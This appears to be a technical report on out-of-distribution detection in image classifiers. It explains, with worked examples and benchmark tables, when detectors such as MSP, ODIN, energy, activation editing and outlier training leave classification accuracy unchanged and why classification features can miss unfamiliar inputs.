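# Out-of-distribution detection and classification accuracy when the detector reuses the classifier's features

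## How a classifier is made to detect unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples and has no label for anything else. A network trained only on cats, dogs and horses will label a photograph of a bicycle as one of the three. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed out that classifiers often assign a high probability to a badly wrong answer, so the output gives no warning of the error.

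Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person or another system can deal with them. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. It should reject a selfie instead of naming a dish. Under their definition, detection also should not harm the classification of ordinary inputs. Many detectors reuse the classifier's outputs or internal activations, and people often claim that this sharing lowers classification accuracy. Whether it does depends on how the detector attaches to the classifier, which is easiest to see by following one picture through the network.

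### From image to label

Suppose the picture shows a cat. The network receives it as a grid of pixel values and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one, using weights learned in training. The second-to-last layer outputs a vector of activations called the penultimate features, usually written *z*. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of these features, but this example uses two, with *z* = (2, 1).

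The final layer is linear. It turns the features into one real-valued score per class, the logits:

*v* = *Wz* + *b*

Here *W* holds a row of weights for each class and *b* a constant for each class. Let the constants be zero and the rows be (2, 0) for cat, (0, 3) for dog and (0.5, 0) for horse. The logits are then 4, 3 and 1. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

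*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ)

This gives 70.5% for cat, 26.0% for dog and 3.5% for horse, so the network outputs the label "cat". The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, because the exponential increases with its argument. The division makes the three probabilities add up to one for every input, even when the input shows a bicycle, and none of them is the probability of "something else".

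Training adjusts the weights in all the layers together to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. This loss has no term for pictures from outside the classes.

### Score, threshold, decision

A detector adds a second output by computing a score *S*(*x*) for each input *x* and comparing it with a threshold λ. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the usual rule, which accepts the input as in-distribution if *S*(*x*) ≥ λ and otherwise rejects it as OOD. If the score for the cat picture were its largest probability, 0.705, a threshold of 0.6 would accept it and a threshold of 0.8 would reject it. Some papers reverse the scale, so that a high score marks an unfamiliar input. The choice makes no substantive difference, and a high score means a familiar input throughout this report.

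The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is older than OOD detection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks to lower the error rate by answering for fewer inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe such a system as a classifier *h* and a selection function *g*. The system outputs *h*(*x*) when *g*(*x*) reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. This notation separates which label an input gets from whether the user receives that label, a distinction people usually don't make when they talk about "the model's accuracy".

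An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, like a new photograph of a cat taken in much the same way as the training photographs. An OOD input comes from a different distribution, and in this literature it usually belongs to none of the trained classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, use the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. Their formal definition requires the training distribution to put arbitrarily little probability wherever the OOD distribution puts substantial probability. They also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data and are hard to detect, from far-OOD inputs, which are easier. For the cat, dog and horse network, a fox would be a near-OOD input and a handwritten digit would be a far-OOD input.

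A covariate-shifted input, such as a blurry photograph of a dog, belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same, from semantic shift, which introduces new classes. Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still label it a dog. That convention suits most image classification, but Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the system to reject any input that differs from its training data, even one from a familiar class.

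### Measuring detection

With a stricter threshold, the detector catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs, so the number of mistakes at one arbitrary threshold is a poor measure of the detector. Two other measures address this problem in different ways.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. For example, a detector might score twenty ID images and five OOD images. Seventeen of the ID images score 0.80 or more, and the other three score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The OOD images score 0.75, 0.65, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The highest threshold that accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images also score above 0.60, so FPR95 is 40%.

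AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe it as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Twenty ID images and five OOD images make 100 pairs. The seventeen high-scoring ID images each score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 85 pairs. The ID images at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 score higher than four, three and two OOD images respectively, which brings the total to 94 pairs and the AUROC to 94%. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

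The same detector can therefore have an AUROC of 94% and an FPR95 of 40%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID images with the lowest scores. If the image at 0.60 had scored 0.80, the threshold would have risen to 0.70 and FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 94% to 96%.

Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positive, which can affect comparisons between their false positive rates. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions once the sign of the score is reversed, but under the second, the false positive rate, taken literally, is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

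Neither measure accounts for how often OOD inputs occur in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector set to accept 95% of ID inputs will wrongly reject about fifty of every thousand inputs and correctly reject at most one. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

### Two meanings of accuracy

Whether rejecting those fifty pictures counts as a loss of accuracy depends on how accuracy is defined. ID accuracy is the share of ID test inputs that the classifier labels correctly when it must label all of them. Rabanser and Papernot call this full-coverage accuracy, where coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts. Accuracy after rejection is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

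Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 ID images correctly, and a detector then rejects five of the 100. If the classifier mislabeled all five, 90 of the remaining 95 labels are correct, and accuracy after rejection is 94.7%. If it labeled all five correctly, 85 of the remaining 95 are correct, and accuracy after rejection is 89.5%. ID accuracy is 90% in both cases because no label has changed. With five rejections, 94.7% is the highest accuracy possible. Rabanser and Papernot show that with ID accuracy *a* and coverage *c*, accuracy after rejection cannot exceed *a*/*c*, or 100% when *c* is at most *a*.

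Any OOD input the detector accepts lowers accuracy on the accepted images, because any label it receives is wrong. If ten OOD images are added to the hundred and the detector accepts four of them, accuracy falls to 90 out of 99 (90.9%) in the favourable case and 85 out of 99 (85.9%) in the unfavourable one.

A detector can also do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) divides inputs into ID inputs classified correctly, ID inputs classified incorrectly, and OOD inputs. FPR95 and AUROC penalise a detector for giving a low score to any ID input. But Xia and Bouganis observe that rejecting a misclassified ID input does no harm to someone who only wants correct answers. A detector that raises the scores of all ID inputs, including misclassified ones, can therefore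 improve its AUROC while accepting more misclassified inputs.

### Four ways to attach the detector

The claim that OOD detection reduces classification accuracy is usually narrower in the papers than in summaries of them. *BOOST* (Vijendran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on classifying paintings, cites studies that found trade-offs in models trained for classification and OOD detection at once, and attributes these trade-offs largely to changes in the architecture or the training method. *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* (2021) also attributes the loss to methods that change the network or its training, and claims only that they sometimes cause it. Shortening the claim to "detectors that share features reduce accuracy" omits the condition that makes it plausible, a change to the network or its training.

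A network trained only to separate its classes can ignore differences between inputs that don't help with that task, but a detector may need those differences to recognize unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) describes a potential tension, because forcing the features to register such differences can make accurate classification harder. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns how training changes the features, so it gives no reason to expect lower accuracy when the detector leaves them unchanged.

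Surveys mostly sort detectors by whether they require retraining, and call any detector that works on an already trained network "post-hoc". That category is too broad for studying classification accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues divide it into methods that only compute a score and methods that modify activations at test time. Using that division, and treating detectors with their own parameters separately, gives four arrangements to consider.

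A read-only score is computed from an unmodified classifier, and the label still comes from the normal forward pass. Examples include maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN, the energy score, and scores that measure how far an input's penultimate features lie from those of the training images. These scores leave the classifier's weights, features, logits and labels unchanged, so its in-distribution (ID) accuracy cannot change. Accuracy after rejection can still rise or fall, because the score determines which predictions are kept.

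Activation editing leaves the weights unchanged but clips, prunes or rescales the features at test time before computing the score. Two well-known examples are ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, and ASH, which prunes and rescales them. An edit changes the logits and can change the label. In the cat example, capping every feature at 1 turns *z* = (2, 1) into (1, 1). The logits for cat, dog and horse become 2, 3 and 0.5, and the label switches from cat to dog. ID accuracy can therefore fall if the system takes its labels from the edited features. If it uses the original features for the label and the edited copy only for the score, ID accuracy is as safe as with a read-only score, but the final layer must run twice. Krumpl and colleagues say that post-hoc methods in general preserve ID performance, but activation editing is guaranteed to do so only when the labels come from the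 original features.

Retraining the classifier puts everything in play. In outlier training, the best-known form, the network also trains on auxiliary OOD examples. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a loss term for these examples and minimises the total over the classifier's own parameters. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the total as

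ID loss + λ × outlier loss

where λ is now a weight that balances the two aims, not a threshold. A common outlier loss pushes the probabilities for an outlier towards equality, so that a bicycle would get a third each for cat, dog and horse. The same weights process bicycles and cats, and an adjustment made for one can shift the features, logits and labels of the other. Other methods retrain without outliers, for instance by changing the loss on the ID data or adding a branch that estimates confidence, and the same reasoning applies to them. ID accuracy could fall, and it could also rise. Either way the proper comparison is with the network that ordinary training would have produced on the same data.

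A separate detector has its own parameters, and training or using it does not change the classifier's weights or labels. It may work directly from the pixels. Generative models that estimate how probable an input is under the training data, which *DAVIS* (2026) lists as their own family, can be used this way. A separate detector may also take the classifier's features as its input. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) feeds the original training set through an existing classifier and trains a one-class model on the output of an early layer. A one-class model learns what familiar data look like without seeing any outliers. Although this detector shares features with the classifier, ID accuracy stays fixed, and only accuracy after rejection can change. The detector does require extra memory and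 computation.

A small change in how a detector is trained can determine whether it alters the classifier. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) considers a discriminator that learns to tell in-distribution from out-of-distribution training images. It can be a separate network alongside an ordinary classifier, or the two can be trained together on a shared representation. In joint training, the discriminator's errors adjust layers that the classifier also uses, so this counts as retraining the classifier when assessing accuracy, even though the detector has its own output.

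## Why reading a score leaves the label unchanged

A read-only score cannot change ID accuracy, because the classifier computes the label without it. For an input *x* with logits *v*(*x*), the label is the class with the largest logit:

*ŷ*(*x*) = argmaxᵢ *v*ᵢ(*x*)

The detection score *S*(*x*) does not appear in this formula, so the choice of score does not change any label. This is true for any function of the logits, features or pixels, even one that detects out-of-distribution inputs very badly.

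The system must still take its label from the original logits. MSP, ODIN and energy all transform the logits to compute a score, and ODIN also changes the image. Taking the label from the transformed values by mistake is harmless with MSP and impossible with energy, but with ODIN it can change the label.

### MSP and energy

Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the predicted class:

*S*_MSP(*x*) = maxᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ)

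The softmax keeps the logits in order, so the class with the largest probability is still the original label. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using that probability as the detection score after finding that it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or OOD inputs. The probability itself can be badly misleading. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%. The AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 90%, because detection depends only on how the scores compare, and most real digits scored higher than the noise.

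Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with a quantity they call the energy:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ)

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detection score is −*E*(*x*). Energy is a single number that doesn't correspond to any class, so computing it produces no second label that a system could use by mistake.

Suppose one image has logits (4, 1, 0) and another has (2, −1, −2). The second set is the first with 2 subtracted from every logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both images have the same MSP:

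1 / (1 + exp(−3) + exp(−4)) = 0.936

The two images have energies of −4.07 and −2.07. A detector that requires −*E*(*x*) to be at least 3 accepts the first image and rejects the second, while no threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) can separate them. Both images keep the label of the first class whichever score the detector uses.

The two scores are related by

log *S*_MSP(*x*) = maxᵢ *v*ᵢ(*x*) + *E*(*x*)

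For the first image, the top logit plus the energy is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of the top softmax probability, 0.936. Liu and colleagues argue that ID images tend to have both a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the difference a detector could use. In their example, a classifier of animals and vehicles gives a house-number image a top probability of 0.99 and an ID image 1.0. The negative energies of the two images are much further apart, at 7.11 and 11.19.

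"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also says that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would make it a principled measure of familiarity. The worked example gives reason for caution, because the images with logits (4, 1, 0) and (2, −1, −2) would have the same cross-entropy loss whichever class was correct. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so ordinary training does not directly constrain the common level of the logits, which affects energy but not MSP. Trained networks often give ID images higher logits, but later results show that how reliably they do so varies between networks.

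### ODIN's temperature

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax:

*p*ᵢ(*x*; *T*) = exp(*v*ᵢ/*T*) / Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ/*T*)

If *v*ᵢ is greater than *v*ⱼ, then *v*ᵢ/*T* is greater than *v*ⱼ/*T* for every positive *T*, so the order of the classes cannot change. In the earlier cat example, with logits 4, 3 and 1, a temperature of 1,000 changes the probabilities from 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% to 33.38%, 33.34% and 33.28%, and cat still has the highest probability.

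Such nearly equal probabilities can rank images better. At *T* = 1, MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and its closest rival. At a high temperature, it depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dog, for which the dog logit was close to the cat logit but far above those for car and truck. Suppose such a photograph has logits (8, 7, 0) and an unfamiliar image has (3, 0, 0). At *T* = 1 their scores are 0.731 and 0.909, so the unfamiliar image wrongly scores higher. At *T* = 1,000 they are 0.3343 and 0.3340, so the dog photograph scores higher, as it should. Raising the temperature reverses the ranking of the two images but keeps the order of the classes within each image.

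Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that a linear transformation of the logits preserves the top class for every input only if it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number and adds the same number to each. Dividing by *T* meets this condition, as does subtracting 2 in the energy example. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, subtract each class's average logit before computing an energy score, which can change the top class because the averages differ. If the averages for cat, dog and horse were 3, 1 and 1, the logits 4, 3 and 1 would become 1, 2 and 0, and dog would replace cat as the top class. Their detector uses the adjusted logits only for its score, so the classifier's label would still be cat.

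### ODIN's change to the image

ODIN also moves the image slightly before computing the score:

*x̃* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log *p*_ŷ(*x*; *T*))

Here *ŷ* is the class predicted for the original image and ε is a small step size. The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise that class's probability, and ODIN moves each value by ε in that direction. The detection score is the largest softmax probability of *x̃* at temperature *T*. Training uses gradients to change the weights, but ODIN changes only a copy of the image and leaves the weights unchanged.

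A small step of size ε raises the logarithm of the predicted class's probability by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images, so the step raises their scores more. They tried temperatures up to 1,000 and steps up to 0.004.

ODIN's instructions are to classify the original image once the detector accepts it. This needs no additional pass through the network, because ODIN already classifies the original to find the predicted label *ŷ*. The `detectors` library computes that label inside its ODIN function but returns only the score, so the user has to get the label from a normal call to the classifier. The function's default perturbation step size is zero, so by default it applies only temperature scaling.

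If a system took the label from *x̃*, the label could change even when the step raises the probability of the originally predicted class, as intended. Suppose the probabilities are (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) before the step and (0.42, 0.45, 0.13) after it. The first class gains two percentage points, but the second gains ten and becomes the label.

At *T* = 1 this can happen only to uncertain predictions. If the predicted class starts above 50% and its probability rises, no other class can overtake it. The direction of the step also helps, as the gradient is a weighted sum over the rival classes:

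∇ₓ log *p*_ŷ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∇ₓ(*v*_ŷ − *v*ⱼ), summed over *j* ≠ *ŷ*

Of the other classes, the runner-up has the largest weight, so the step tends to widen the gap between it and the predicted class, which is the gap that matters most for the label. With only two classes, a sufficiently small step cannot narrow this gap.

These protections are weaker at *T* = 1,000. The rival classes have nearly equal weight, so the step raises the average gap between the label's logit and theirs, which can grow even while the smallest gap closes. The dog photograph with logits (8, 7, 0) has a 73.1% probability for its label at *T* = 1. If a step changed its logits to (8, 8.1, −2), the original label's probability at *T* = 1,000 would rise from 0.33433 to 0.33443, as intended, but the second class would have 0.33446 and become the label.

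For any *T*, a small enough step does not change the label unless the top two logits are exactly tied. To first order, a step of ε can reduce the logit gap between the predicted class and another class by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of that gap's gradient components. The example that starts at 0.40 and 0.35 has a logit gap of 0.13. An image with logits (4, 1, 0) has a gap of 3, so its gradient would have to be more than twenty times as large for the same step to change its label. Label changes should therefore be rare at ODIN's step sizes and occur mostly in images the classifier was already close to labelling differently.

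An experiment on a related method supports this. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) also push an image towards its predicted class, but they do it to resist deliberate attacks, and they take the label from the altered image. They used two steps of 0.15 each, nominally almost forty times ODIN's largest, and found "virtually no impact on clean accuracy". They argue that correctly classified images must stay correct by construction, but the example with three close probabilities shows that this is not always true. Their result also concerns overall accuracy, in which changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel, and their gradient corresponds to *T* = 1. The result makes a large loss of accuracy from ODIN's much smaller steps unlikely, but using the original label removes the risk entirely and needs no extra computation.

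### The published accuracy figures

Liu and colleagues report both accuracy and detection results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Their comparison also includes the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. The detection results are averages over six OOD test sets, and all figures are percentages.

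| Score | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.16 | 51.04 | 90.90 | 24.04 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| ODIN | 5.16 | 35.71 | 91.09 | 24.04 | 74.64 | 77.43 |
| Energy | 5.16 | 33.01 | 91.88 | 24.04 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 5.16 | 37.08 | 93.27 | 24.04 | 54.04 | 84.12 |

The test error is the same for all four scores, as the derivation requires. This is more a consistency check than independent evidence, because the four rows describe the same network and probably repeat one measurement of its error.

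The same caution applies to the larger benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which lists an ID accuracy of 76.18% for every post-hoc method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. These methods include ReAct and ASH, which edit activations and can change labels, so the accuracy column appears to repeat the base classifier's figure. That figure is correct for read-only scores, but it is not evidence that editing activations does no harm to accuracy.

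### The price in detection

Leaving the network unchanged limits what a detector can achieve. On CIFAR-10, the energy score had the lowest FPR95 of the four scores but still accepted a third of OOD images. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same network with outliers, FPR95 fell to 3.32%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues later excluded one of the six OOD sets, a collection of resized scene photographs, from their benchmark because visible resizing artefacts made the images too easy to detect. ODIN's early results also came largely from easy comparisons. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues used ODIN to cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped photographs from another dataset. When they trained the same kind of network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

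Energy's advantage over MSP also depends on the type of OOD input. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.47% for energy and 85.23% for MSP on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, MSP scored slightly higher than energy, with 76.02% against 75.89%.

In 2026, Gursoy and Mansard compared 15 existing detectors on ImageNet, using four trained networks. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, a newer design. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images. It also includes GEN, a newer read-only score based on how spread out the class probabilities are.

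| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| ODIN | 82.1 | 89.4 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| GEN | 83.3 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 86.2 |

The CIFAR-10 ranking holds on the two convolutional networks but not on the transformers, where MSP beats both of the scores meant to replace it. *DAVIS* found a similar reversal on a convolutional network, so the type of network does not fully explain the change. Energy did worse than MSP on EfficientNet-b0 (an FPR95 of 80.50% against 67.13%) but better on DenseNet-121 (53.00% against 64.56%). Adding energy to an existing classifier because of its CIFAR-10 results could therefore produce a worse detector than MSP, although the classifier's labels would stay the same.

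The loss in detection performance from using a read-only score also depends on the network. In Gursoy and Mansard's comparison, SCALE, which rescales activations, reached an AUROC of 88.9% on ResNet-50, six points above energy, but only 67.0% on ViT-B/16. Averaged over the four networks, the seven best detectors were all read-only, led by the feature-based CADRef at 87.1%. MSP, ODIN and energy therefore did poorly partly because of their formulas, since other read-only scores can perform better on the same network.

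In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found a more extreme case with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. On natural photographs, MSP had an AUROC of 88% to 95% and energy had 98% or more. On microscope images of bowel tissue, with some tissue types as the known classes and others as OOD inputs, MSP fell to 29.9% and energy to 43.6%. Both are worse than chance, so both scores tended to rank the unfamiliar tissue as more familiar than the known types. A Mahalanobis score computed from the same unmodified model reached 79.6%, so the model's features did contain information for separating the two groups.

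## Why features learned for classification can miss unfamiliar inputs

A detection score that only reads the classifier's features does not change its predicted labels, but it can use only the information those features contain. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. This limitation is the main reason to alter a classifier that already works.

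### What training lets a network discard

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* illustrates the problem with inputs made of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of *x*₁, occasionally flipped by noise, so the most accurate classifier uses only *x*₁. That classifier gives the same output for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), even though the first point is far from the training data, with *x*₂ a thousand standard deviations from its mean.

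Suppose the network has a single penultimate feature, *z* = *x*₁. Both points have *z* = 1, which is an ordinary value, so they have the same logits, energy and distance from the training features. For OOD inputs that differ from the training data only in *x*₂, every score based on *z* has an AUROC of 50%.

Whether this is a fault depends on what *x*₂ measures. If it is a medical reading, a doctor would want to know about the abnormal value. If it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The labels are the same in both cases, so the classifier cannot learn from them whether an abnormal *x*₂ matters.

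The example shows that a network may discard *x*₂, but not why it would. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, give a reason for linear networks. Let each input be *x* = *ya* + *s*, where the label *y* is 1 or −1, *a* is a fixed direction and *s* is noise unrelated to the label. The network computes features *z* = *Ax* and a single logit *w*ᵀ*z*, and training minimises

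E[log(1 + exp(−*y w*ᵀ*Ax*))] + (γ/2)(‖*w*‖² + ‖*A*‖²)

The first term is the classification loss and the second penalises large weights. Any part of *A* that responds to directions perpendicular to *a* adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best solution has no such part. An OOD input that differs from a familiar one by a perpendicular shift δ then has the same features, because *A*δ = 0. This requires that the noise perpendicular to *a* gives no information about the noise along *a*. Otherwise the network could use the perpendicular noise to cancel the noise along *a*, and would keep both directions. Even when the condition holds, only the weight penalty removes the extra directions, because a feature that the final layer ignores does not affect the classification loss.

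An earlier paper from the same group, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proves a more general result for training sets that come from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. It divides each input into domain features *x*_d, which mark it as an X-ray, and class features, which identify the disease, and assumes that the two are independent. Suppose training finds a representation *z* that keeps everything relevant to the label and minimises

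*I*(*x*; *z*) − β*I*(*z*; *y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0, which means that the features contain no information about whether the image is an X-ray. The weak point is the assumption that training minimises this expression exactly, which ordinary training does not do. The paper also acknowledges that its experiments do not measure *I*(*x*_d; *z*) directly.

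The group trained a ResNet-50 on two thirds of the tissue types in a set of colon images. As expected, MSP struggled with images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and street scenes. It had to reject 53.0% of the familiar tissue images to catch 95% of them. A detector using nearest-neighbour distances in the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad range of images without labels, rejected almost no familiar images to catch the same share. On the tissue types left out of training, however, the DINOv2 detector had to reject 67.4% of familiar images, against 40.0% for the same distance measured in the ResNet-50's features. Training on the classes had therefore preserved information useful for spotting new tissue types, but lost information about what tissue looks like in general.

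Detection can also fail when the features are learned without labels. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that under the same kind of compression, detection must fail if the unlabelled training objective is independent of the labels that define the known classes.

How much a network discards also varies with the data. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the 2,048 penultimate features of a ResNet-50 trained on six tissue types had variation equivalent to about five independent directions. After training on five types of rock, whose photographs vary much more within each type, the figure was 308.

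### Unusual features, uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detecting OOD inputs with a supervised classifier is misconceived. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, while logit-based scores measure whether the network's prediction among the known classes is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and they fail in different ways.

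In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dog images overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Separating the three training classes did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

To estimate the overlap in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on OOD images, which a real detector would not have in advance. They treat its AUROC as a proxy for the best AUROC any feature-based detector could achieve, and call the shortfall from 100% irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, the irreducible error was more than 5% even for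 the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for this error. A linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary through the same features might do better. The Mahalanobis score has curved boundaries. The oracle also uses only the penultimate features, while a detector can use earlier layers, as Abdelzad and colleagues' detector does, or the pixels themselves. The error also comes from one trained network, so it does not limit what a differently trained network could do at the same accuracy.

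Even when the features contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, a distance computed over hundreds of features can also work poorly because many of them are irrelevant to those inputs. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the 32 to 256 most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in a vision transformer, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

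Logit-based scores are affected by any overlap in the features, since the network computes its logits from them. They also reflect uncertainty about the label, which can be mistaken for unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the thousand classes, so a good classifier should have low confidence on them even though they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 60%. The opposite error occurred in a small network trained on automobiles and trucks, which labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

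Their test on text is less convincing. A BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached 96.3% accuracy on its own data. With each of four logit-based scores, the detector accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, as it would with a random score. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so its pairs are covariate-shifted inputs that a user may well want the model to accept.

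### The remedies that Li and colleagues reject

Larger networks help. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network. Li and colleagues object that the improvement is slow, that some OOD inputs still overlap with familiar ones, and that the distance still includes irrelevant features.

They also tested hybrid scores, which combine features and logits. Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to MSP improved the detection of textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or ImageNet-OOD. This fits their argument, because combining two scores cannot recover information that is missing from the features both scores use.

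A network trained with outliers can still choose only among the known classes, and the features that identify one set of outliers may not identify another. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Detection improved on most test sets but not on handwritten digits. ID accuracy fell, and accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. This is their only experiment that directly shows a loss of accuracy. It covers one network design, one set of outliers and one weight on the outlier loss, so it doesn't establish that outlier training always reduces accuracy.

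Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar limitation. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

Generative models estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of familiar inputs directly, but Li and colleagues argue that this density alone does not determine the odds that an input is OOD, which depend on the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD)/*p*(*x*). In their example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The best model of the ID data has mean 0, and using its density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the ID data very badly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because the score then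 falls as *x* increases.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because choosing to move the mean left requires knowing that the OOD inputs lie to the right. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the badly fitted model would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the accurate one would still have 85.5%. The missing ratio is a problem for every detector built without information about the OOD inputs, whether or not it shares features with a classifier.

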